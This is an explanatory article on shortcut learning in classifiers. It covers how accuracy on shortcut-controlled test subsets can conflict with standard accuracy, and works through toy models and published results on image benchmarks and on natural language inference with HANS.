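# Standard accuracy and accuracy on test subsets controlled for shortcuts: when the two conflict and how to read the gap

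## What a shortcut-controlled subset measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, and researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and some rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not part of the task and can fail elsewhere. To learn how much a model depends on such a cue, researchers also measure its accuracy on examples where the cue does not help. The two scores often rise together, but sometimes a change raises the second and lowers the first, and it is then unclear whether the model has become better or worse.

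Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can often identify cows by recognising pasture. In this usual example, grass is the shortcut and the cow is the core feature, the part of the input that should determine the answer. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a model can fail when the grass is missing. A commercial image-labelling service labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest label it gave was "mammal".

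Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird pictures. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, a lake in the background is a shortcut. If the task is to name the habitat, a model should use the lake and ignore the bird. Some shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

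Researchers in separate fields found such cues and gave them different names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading its questioners' faces. A pneumonia detector turned out to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. A language model that seemed to follow arguments fell to chance accuracy once its test no longer contained superficial word cues. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered these cases and argued that they were symptoms of one problem. They use "shortcut" for the decision rule that a model learns and "shortcut feature" for the cue. They also recommended routinely testing models on data unlike their training data. The paper gave the field a common term, but the 2024 survey still found the research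 scattered across terms, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still lists several names for the problem.

Other tests are needed because a standard test set is drawn in the same way as the training data, shortcuts included, so a rule that exploits a shortcut works as well there as it did in training. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the stars were larger,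 and accuracy on the standard test set could not have shown which of these rules the network was using.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data drawn differently from the training data, may reveal reliance on a shortcut, but it may also change many other things. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Its error was 19.06% at the locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones. The new locations had different backgrounds, cameras and lighting, so the rise in error alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A controlled subset instead targets one named shortcut, using test examples chosen or built so that this shortcut does not reliably give the right answer.

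### Conflicting, neutral and edited examples

Suppose a model has to tell cows from gulls, and its training photographs mostly show cows on grass and gulls on sand. The model can use the background as a shortcut. A cow on grass is an aligned example, because the shortcut gives the right answer. A cow on sand is a conflicting example, because the shortcut gives "gull". A cow in front of a plain wall is neutral, because the wall carries no information about the label. A researcher can also remove the shortcut by painting the grass out of a photograph of a cow.

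A model that looks only at the background and reads it perfectly gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong, so it scores 0% on a conflicting subset. On neutral examples and the edited pictures it can only guess, so it scores about 50% if there are two equally common classes. A poor result is therefore most informative on a conflicting subset, because a score well below chance is hard to explain unless something is misleading the model.

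In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test called ImageNet-9 from photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph of the same class (aligned), a random class (neutral), or the next class in a fixed order (conflicting). Another version had a black background. A model they trained on backgrounds alone scored 45.8% on the aligned version, 17.1% on the neutral one and 11.5% on the conflicting one, compared with 11.1% expected by chance.

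The last figure is well above 0, partly because this model misidentifies the class of the background more than half the time. If its mistakes fell evenly on the other eight classes, about 7% of its answers on conflicting pictures would be right by luck. The rest may come from the editing, since Xiao and colleagues warn that pasted pictures can keep small traces of the original background. Accuracy near 0 therefore describes a model that follows a shortcut consistently, and a model that follows the same shortcut less reliably can seem hardly to use it.

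A model can score well on conflicting examples and still rely on the shortcut. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on the conflicting version, in which every background belongs to the next class along. It reached 78.1% on conflicting test pictures but only 53.3% on neutral and 48.5% on aligned ones, because it had learned to predict the class before the one the background belongs to. The conflicting score alone would not have revealed this, so it is safest to report a neutral or aligned subset as well.

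### Where the examples come from

The easiest way to get a controlled subset is to split an existing test set by a rule, which requires no new or altered examples. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, a 2023 paper on breast-cancer detection, used data from the US and the UK in which cancer was more common among the UK images. A model could therefore learn to use the country of origin as a cue for cancer. The aligned subset consists of UK cancers and US non-cancers, and the conflicting subset consists of UK non-cancers and US cancers. But a rule can also separate examples by features other than the shortcut. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) split a set of questions about images according to whether simple rules could answer them. The rules could answer most yes-or-no questions but not most questions beginning with "what", "where" or "why". These two kinds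 of question would differ in difficulty even for a model that used no shortcut.

Researchers can also collect new examples, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with each kind shown on a common and a less common background. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of polar bears on grass. The photographs are unedited, so this result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of image processing.

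Reliance on backgrounds explains only part of the accuracy gap between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups. Wang and colleagues kept the classes and backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5%, so anything else that made a photograph hard could also have helped to put it in the hard group. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animals and placed them on grey, which should have removed the gap if the background explained all of it. For one large CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimated which region of each image drove the prediction. They attributed a similar share of errors to the background in the easy and hard groups, 6.23% and 7.26%. Many more errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a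 cheetah.

Editing existing examples, as in ImageNet-9, avoids this problem because the same object appears in every version, but the editing itself can lower accuracy. A model trained on the original photographs scored 85.95% on original test pictures and 73.80% on objects pasted onto a different background of the same class. Accuracy fell by 12 points even though the background still pointed to the right answer. Because a drop from original to edited pictures combines the loss of the shortcut with damage from the editing, Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on the background by comparing one pasted version with another.

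### How the two scores can move apart

When aligned and conflicting examples together make up the standard test set, simple arithmetic ties the scores together:

standard accuracy = (share aligned × accuracy on aligned) + (share conflicting × accuracy on conflicting)

If the set also contains neutral examples, they add a third term of the same form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, computed average accuracy this way for a set of bird photographs, weighting each group by its share of the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same calculation. The identity holds because accuracy is an average over examples. It does not hold for AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, because AUC is computed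 from pairs of examples and some pairs contain one example from each subset.

Suppose a test set has 80% aligned and 20% conflicting examples. A model that scores 90 on the aligned examples and 60 on the conflicting ones has a standard accuracy of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. After an intervention, meaning a change to the data, training or model that should reduce reliance on the shortcut, it scores 86 and 72, for a standard accuracy of 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 72 = 83.2. The controlled score, which is accuracy on the conflicting examples, rose by 12 points, and standard accuracy fell by 0.8.

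Nothing odd has happened. With four aligned examples for every conflicting one, each point lost on the aligned side cancels four points gained on the other. The intervention gained 12 points, so it could afford to lose 3, and it lost 4. The verdict depends on the mix:

| Share of aligned examples | Before (90 aligned, 60 conflicting) | After (86 aligned, 72 conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | 79.0 |
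| 75% | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 80% | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| 95% | 88.5 | 85.3 |

The rows compare the same two models and differ only in how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the test data, which may depend on how the photographs were collected. A model that always follows the shortcut and uses nothing else would score 80 in the third row and 95 in the last, where it would beat both of the others.

Average accuracy can therefore hide almost complete failure on a small group. In one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, a model with 93.8% average accuracy scored 6.7% on its worst group. The rarest group in that dataset has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data, so even a score of zero on that group would lower the average by little more than one point.

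The identity allows the two scores to diverge but does not require it. Whether they do depends on the data and on how the model is trained. Among five pretrained models that Xiao and colleagues tested, those more accurate on the standard ImageNet test were also more accurate on random backgrounds, where scores ranged from 56.1% for the model with the lowest standard accuracy to 77.6% for the one with the highest. In 2025, Rubinstein and colleagues reported 91.9% on the same random backgrounds for a CLIP model with no further training.

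Xiao and colleagues compared a network trained on the original photographs with one trained on pictures with random backgrounds. The second network was more accurate on pictures with neutral backgrounds (71.53% versus 53.58%) and conflicting backgrounds (71.09% versus 48.77%), but less accurate on the original photographs (73.23% versus 85.95%). Losing the background as a useful cue probably explains only part of that drop, because the second network had never trained on an unedited photograph, and the two networks were close, at 73.80% and 71.33%, on pictures with the object pasted onto a background of the right class.

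The well-known trade-off between accuracy and resistance to adversarial perturbations is a separate problem. These perturbations are tiny changes to an input, computed to make a model err, and training against them tends to lower standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds the loss smaller in recent models but still substantial. Adversarial tests use worst-case changes to any input, whereas a controlled subset tests reliance on one named cue, so a method that helps with the first may not help with the second. When Xiao and colleagues tried adversarial training, it did not reduce reliance on backgrounds.

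## When a trade-off is unavoidable and when training causes it

Whether a gain on conflicting examples has to lower standard accuracy depends on how much the core feature reveals about the label. If a photograph is too blurry to show which kind of bird it contains, the background provides extra information, and a classifier that ignores it will make more mistakes on the standard test set. If the bird alone is enough to identify the label, ignoring the background need not lower accuracy, and any reliance on the background comes from how the model learned.

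### Two cues that can each be wrong

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and a classifier sees only two cues, each of which is also +1 or −1. The core cue matches the label with probability p and the shortcut matches it with probability r, both above one half. The cues are independent given the label, so an error in one says nothing about whether the other is wrong too. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from the two cues then adds up:

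log-odds of +1 = core cue × log(p / (1 − p)) + shortcut × log(r / (1 − r))

The most accurate rule answers +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. Both terms have the same sign if the cues agree, and the term larger in magnitude determines the sign of the sum if they disagree. The most accurate rule therefore always gives the answer of the more reliable cue, which is the one with the larger log-odds.

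If p = 0.80 and r = 0.90, the log-odds are 1.39 for the core cue and 2.20 for the shortcut, so the best rule follows the shortcut. It gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong. A core-only rule scores 80% on both subsets, because the cues err independently. The cues disagree on 26% of all examples, made up of 18% where the shortcut is right and 8% where the core cue is right. This accounts for the 10-point difference in standard accuracy between the two rules.

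Now raise p to 0.95 and leave r alone. The core cue has log-odds of 2.94 and wins every disagreement.

| Rule | Standard | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut, r = 0.90 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Core only, p = 0.80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Core only, p = 0.95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

With the weaker core cue, no training method can avoid the trade-off. A rule that follows each cue half the time scores 85 overall and 40 on conflicting examples, and each extra point of standard accuracy lowers accuracy on conflicting examples by eight points. Only a better input, such as a sharper photograph, would help. With the stronger core cue, the core-only rule is the most accurate, so robustness doesn't reduce standard accuracy.

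A shortcut can carry extra information without creating this conflict. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut as an input that adds information about the label beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. The shortcut in the second case meets the training half of that definition, because the core cue is right 99.4% of the time when the shortcut agrees with it and 67.9% when it disagrees. The shortcut therefore changes the best rule's confidence but not its answer. Training usually rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers, so it still favors using the shortcut to some degree.

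Colored MNIST, a test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is close to the case where the core cue is weaker than the shortcut. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set. A rule based on colour should therefore score about 85% in training and 10% on the test set, while a rule based on shape should score 75% on both.

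The measured results are close to this. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a robust training method designed for the worst case scored 84.25% in training and 15.24% in the test. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training sets, so optimising for the worse of the two still favours colour. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training set, scored 59.27% in training and 62.75% in the test. Its training accuracy was 25 points below the robust method's. A perfect shape rule would have been only about 9 points below, so the other 16 or so were a shortfall of the method.

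### Cues that vary in strength

Treating cues as binary makes the choice look starker than it usually is, because a background can be faint or obvious, and a clear view of the bird can outweigh it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) models this variation by making each cue a number with bell-shaped noise around a positive or negative centre. The best linear rule for aligned examples adds the shortcut to the core cue, and the best for conflicting examples subtracts it, so no single linear rule is best for both.

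Suppose both centres are at +1 or −1, the noise has variance 1, and 90% of examples are aligned. If the core cue has a weight of 1, the scores depend on the shortcut's weight as follows:

| Weight on the shortcut | Standard | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.25 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 76.7 |
| 0.6 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 63.4 |
| 1 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 50.0 |

Standard accuracy peaks when the weight on the shortcut is about 0.6, so a model that starts at 1 can improve both scores by relying less on the shortcut. Below 0.6 there is a real trade-off, though the loss in standard accuracy is small at first. Going from 0.6 to 0.25 lowers standard accuracy by 1.2 points and raises accuracy on conflicting examples by 13, while going from 0.25 to 0 lowers standard accuracy by another 3.4 points and raises accuracy on conflicting examples by 7.5. A particular model may therefore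 be losing accuracy unnecessarily, even where some trade-off is unavoidable.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) distinguish unavoidable trade-offs from those caused by training, for fairness between demographic groups. The data distribution determines a frontier of models that cannot improve in either fairness or accuracy without getting worse in the other. A model trained on a limited sample may fall short of that frontier, in which case it could improve in both.

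### Why models use shortcuts they do not need

As the noise in the core cue shrinks, the best rule puts relatively less weight on the shortcut, and with no noise it ignores the shortcut. Yet models rely on shortcuts even then. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why, using tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut takes only two values in training, is independent of the core feature given the label, and enters the model as a separate input. A rule that uses only the core feature would score 100% on every subset, so the data don't force a trade-off between standard accuracy and accuracy on the controlled subsets.

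Their explanation depends on the margin. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, and an example's margin is how far that sum lies on the correct side of zero. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, many sets of weights separate them. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training loss. Given enough time, it approaches the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

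On a toy dataset with four points (cows and camels, each on grass and on sand), this solution gives the shortcut no weight, however strong the correlation. Real images behave differently because fitting more of them takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this increase on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They did not explain the increase, but suspected that it occurs because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases.

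A core-only rule has to fit all the images and so needs large weights. The alternative is to let the shortcut deal with the many aligned examples and use the core feature mainly to fit the few conflicting ones. That takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. They measure it by κ, the size of the core weights needed for the conflicting examples alone divided by the size needed for all examples. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, their simplified bound on its weight is

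1 − 2√κ ≤ weight on the shortcut ≤ 1/κ − 1

When κ is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, so the classifier misclassifies any example that had a margin of 1. When κ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards 0.

In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used a table of body measurements and habits to predict whether a person's obesity level was high or low. A max-margin classifier fitted to the original training data got every test case right. They then drew a biased training set in which use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The classifier trained on this set scored 99.5% on test cases where transport use matched the label and 57.2% on those where it didn't. A linear rule could classify both groups perfectly, so the errors came from the training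 sample and the max-margin solution, not from a lack of information in the inputs.

A network can rely on a shortcut that has no visible correlation with the label. In another experiment, the researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the animal, making nearly all of them blue and only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures green. A network lost at least 20 points of accuracy when every test picture was green. The difference between the two colour channels was a scaled copy of the picture, which helped the network identify the animal until the change of tint reversed its sign.

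Slow training is another cause. On the four-point dataset, the max-margin solution does not use the shortcut, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally, so when 90% of examples align with the shortcut and 10% conflict with it, the early updates increase reliance on the shortcut. The steps then shrink as the fit improves, so this reliance fades slowly. The shortcut's influence relative to the core feature falls roughly as 1/log t, where t is training time, so halving it means squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew, and it is worse for stronger shortcuts.

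To isolate it, they made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it conflicted. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, yet a network trained with them was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than one trained without them. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, even the network trained on balanced data was not completely robust, so the two skews probably don't fully explain why neural networks are vulnerable to shortcuts.

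The causes also need different remedies. Duplicating conflicting examples removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric one. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest addressing the geometric skew by scaling down the margins of conflicting examples during training, which makes those examples harder to fit. This works only if someone knows which examples conflict.

### What else makes a shortcut attractive

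Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found the same preference in a linear model with more training examples than weights. Each of their 1,000 examples had a core feature that always predicted the label, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and ten times larger in scale, and 298 noise inputs. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On new data, it scored about 90% on aligned examples, where the shortcut matched the label, and 30% on conflicting ones, where it didn't. This was because the model had used the shortcut for the aligned training examples and memorised the noise in the conflicting ones. Their proof requires that fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict, and that the number of noise inputs and the scale of the shortcut are large enough.

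Puli and colleagues also tried training losses that discourage margins from growing beyond a set level. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was gender. Accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 72.8% with ordinary training to between 79.4% and 82.8% with these losses. They did not report standard accuracy alongside these scores, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the gain came with a drop in standard accuracy.

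A large-scale shortcut has an advantage because even a small weight on it has a large effect. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, removed this advantage by whitening the inputs, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In their synthetic task, the core feature was almost perfect and the shortcut was five times larger. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy overall and on the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise inputs than training examples. Whitening did not change the information in the data, so the failure without it came from training.

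Neural networks may also rely on a shortcut because it is simpler. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. Networks sometimes relied on the easier feature even when it was the worse predictor, and this bias was stronger in nonlinear and deeper models.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved an extreme version for a two-layer network. The label depended on whether two inputs differed (the core feature), while the shortcut was a single input. The network learned the shortcut first, which suppressed the core feature. As the number of inputs grew, accuracy approached 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut had been absent. But the proof assumes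 that the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero. Preliminary evidence suggests that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the shortcut.

### When removing the shortcut costs accuracy

Deleting a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the model relies on it only because of training and the core features determine the answer exactly. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression without noise, with fewer training examples than features, where training picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

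In their simplest example, the target is 2 × z₁ + 2 × z₂ and the shortcut is z₁ + α × z₂, where α is a fixed number. The single training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the shortcut is 1 and the target is 2. Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With the shortcut, the smallest are 1 on z₁ and 1 on the shortcut, because their squares sum to 2 rather than 4. The shortcut contains z₂, so this model's prediction includes α × z₂, even though z₂ is 0 in the only training example. If α is 2, the prediction matches the target exactly. Removing the shortcut increases the error if α is between 0 and 4, and reduces it if α is below 0 or above 4.

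In general, removing a shortcut lowers accuracy when the shortcut relates to the target in much the same way in the directions that training missed as in those it covered. Test groups vary in different directions, so removal can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang also proved that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the shortcut is made independent of the target in the data, and that removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

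They then tested neural networks with only 1,000 labelled examples. On CelebA, the task was to detect lipstick, and the shortcut was an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered standard accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings only. Weighting the four groups by size gives an accuracy with the shortcut of 87.6% on aligned examples and 74.7% on conflicting ones. Without the shortcut, the figures are 82.5% and 82.4%. These nearly equal accuracies resemble those of the core-only rule in the two-cue model, but they don't show that the one-point loss in standard accuracy was unavoidable.

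Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost standard accuracy with unlabelled data. They used the model with the shortcut to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the shortcut on both sets. Its accuracy was 83.2% overall and 58.7% on people with earrings only, which was almost as high as before. The method worked less well on pairs of digits, where the task was to read the left digit and the shortcut was the label of the right one. Standard accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.7%, the same as with the shortcut, but accuracy on pairs with different digits fell from 64.1% to 56.7%.

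### Telling the two apart

The most direct evidence that a trade-off is avoidable is a model that uses the same inputs, matches the original model's standard accuracy, and does better on conflicting examples. One such model is enough if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable, since every method tried may share the same weakness.

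It also helps to estimate how accurate a model can be using the core feature alone. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited accuracy to 75%. Real datasets seldom come with a known limit, so low accuracy from the core feature alone could mean that the feature is weak or that the model hasn't learned it yet. Training on more data can help show which explanation is right. In Khani and Liang's digit task, the gap between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that training caused it. A gap that remains with ample data and several kinds of model is more likely to reflect missing information.

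Changing the training procedure can also help show whether a trade-off is unavoidable, because the information in the data stays the same. Puli and colleagues found that different learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could change worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. If worst-group accuracy rises this way without lowering standard accuracy, the original model had not reached the best trade-off the data allow.

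A model that scores perfectly on conflicting training examples but poorly on conflicting test examples has memorised the training examples, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task. This is a weaker sign that training caused the trade-off, because a large network can also memorise examples whose core feature is unreliable.

Both kinds of loss can occur in one dataset. When Khani and Liang removed identity terms such as "gay" from a test of toxic-comment detection, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, and using unlabelled data raised it only to 89.6%. Among the errors, they found some comments that were toxic about one group but not another, so the identity term was part of the meaning. They also found biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on a harmless statement that a user was gay. A model without the terms loses accuracy on both kinds of comment, but only in the first does it lose information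 it needs to judge toxicity.

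## Sentence inference: gains on HANS and losses on MultiNLI

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Much of the research uses two datasets, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI. To build them, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. This procedure left shortcuts in both datasets. Models trained to avoid these shortcuts have often scored higher on controlled subsets and slightly lower on MultiNLI itself.

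### Telltale words in the hypothesis

The instructions for SNLI gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and a sample hypothesis for each answer. The entailed one mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction had pets sitting on a couch. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns throughout the dataset. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", neutral ones often add a purpose or a cause, and contradictions often contain "no" or "nobody". "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises describe dogs.

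A simple text classifier given only the hypothesis correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched test set, which covers the same genres as the training data. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Gururangan and colleagues called the examples that this classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", so about a third of the SNLI examples and 46% of the MultiNLI ones are hard. The best of three models they tested scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

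As with the hard group in CounterAnimal, some of these examples may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The hard subset also mixes examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label with examples where it points to no label, and it can contain new cues. For example, if all the contradictions containing "no" are in the easy subset, the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses in the hard subset.

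### Word overlap and HANS

Another shortcut compares the premise with the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three versions. A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to appear in an unbroken sequence, and the constituent heuristic requires that sequence to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the examples it applies to. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

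McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around these heuristics. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates for aligned examples and five for conflicting ones, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in total. In one aligned example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". In a conflicting one, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The vocabulary keeps the sentences plausible whichever noun comes first, so a model can't find the answer by rejecting absurd hypotheses. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and the second covers both "neutral" and "contradiction".

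The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. All four got nearly every aligned example right but scored below 10% in most conflicting categories. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

Half of the HANS examples are aligned, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. An overall score of 60% can come from almost 100% on aligned examples and 20% on conflicting ones. HANS is separate from MultiNLI and is not part of the weighted average that makes up standard accuracy, so a model could improve greatly on HANS without any change on MultiNLI.

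### Training against a bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tried to prevent models from learning a known shortcut by giving the shortcut a model of its own. They first train a small bias-only model, which for HANS sees only overlap features such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They then train the main model in combination with it, and finally test the main model alone. The simplest combination is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1:

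combined probability ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

Suppose there are only two answers, the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.8, and the main model is undecided at 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.8. This is off by 0.2 if entailment is the right answer and by 0.8 if it is the wrong one, so the training signal to the main model is four times as strong in the second case. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the bias-only model gets wrong.

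Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, as in the two-cue model above, and it also assumes that the cues are independent given the label. If the main model can identify examples where the shortcut is unreliable, it may learn to cancel the bias-only model's prediction, which leaves it biased in the opposite direction. Learned-Mixin addresses this by multiplying the bias-only model's log probabilities by a weight that the main model computes for each example. The weight can shrink to zero, which turns off the correction, so a variant called Learned-Mixin +H adds a penalty to discourage this.

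Example reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each training example's loss by 1 minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right answer, so the two cases above get weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

Clark and colleagues tested these methods on BERT and on an older recurrent network:

| Training method | BERT: MultiNLI | BERT: HANS | Recurrent: MultiNLI | Recurrent: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
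| Ordinary training | 84.24 | 62.40 | 78.73 | 50.58 |
| Example reweighting | 83.54 | 69.19 | 77.03 | 52.85 |
| Product of experts | 82.97 | 67.92 | 76.63 | 53.69 |
| Learned-Mixin | 84.29 | 64.00 | 78.05 | 51.65 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 83.97 | 66.15 | 74.50 | 53.35 |

With BERT, reweighting gained 6.8 points on HANS and lost 0.7 on MultiNLI. The trade-off was worse for the recurrent network, which gained 2.8 points on HANS and lost 4.2 on MultiNLI with Learned-Mixin +H. The HANS scores for that variant may also be too high, because Clark and colleagues used the test set to choose the strength of its penalty. They applied the same methods to question answering, where standard accuracy also usually fell somewhat.

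One of their experiments shows how much of such a loss can be unavoidable. They added a token to each MultiNLI hypothesis that matched the label 80% of the time. Ordinary training gave 86.5% accuracy on test data with the same pattern and 69.4% when the token was random. The product of experts gave 81.3% and 76.3%. A network trained with random tokens, which carry no information about the label, scored 78.9%, roughly what the network could achieve from the sentences alone. Most of the drop from 86.5% came from losing a cue that did add information.

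Overlap might add information in the same way, but Clark and colleagues suggest another cause. The combined model already does well on the aligned examples, so the main model learns little from them, as if it were trained on less data. If they are right, a method that still uses those examples should be able to avoid the loss.

### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed such a method. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record its probabilities for every training example. They then flatten these probabilities according to β, the probability that a bias-only model gives to the right answer:

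new target for each answer ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − β)

A second model with the same architecture learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities. If the teacher gives the three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a β of 0.8 reduces the first to about 0.47, while a β of 0.1 reduces it only to 0.87. The favoured answer stays the same, so the second model can still learn from every example, but training does not reward it for being confident where the shortcut would have been enough.

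Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times with each method. The scores are averages with standard deviations:

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| Learned-Mixin | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 64.9 ± 2.4 |
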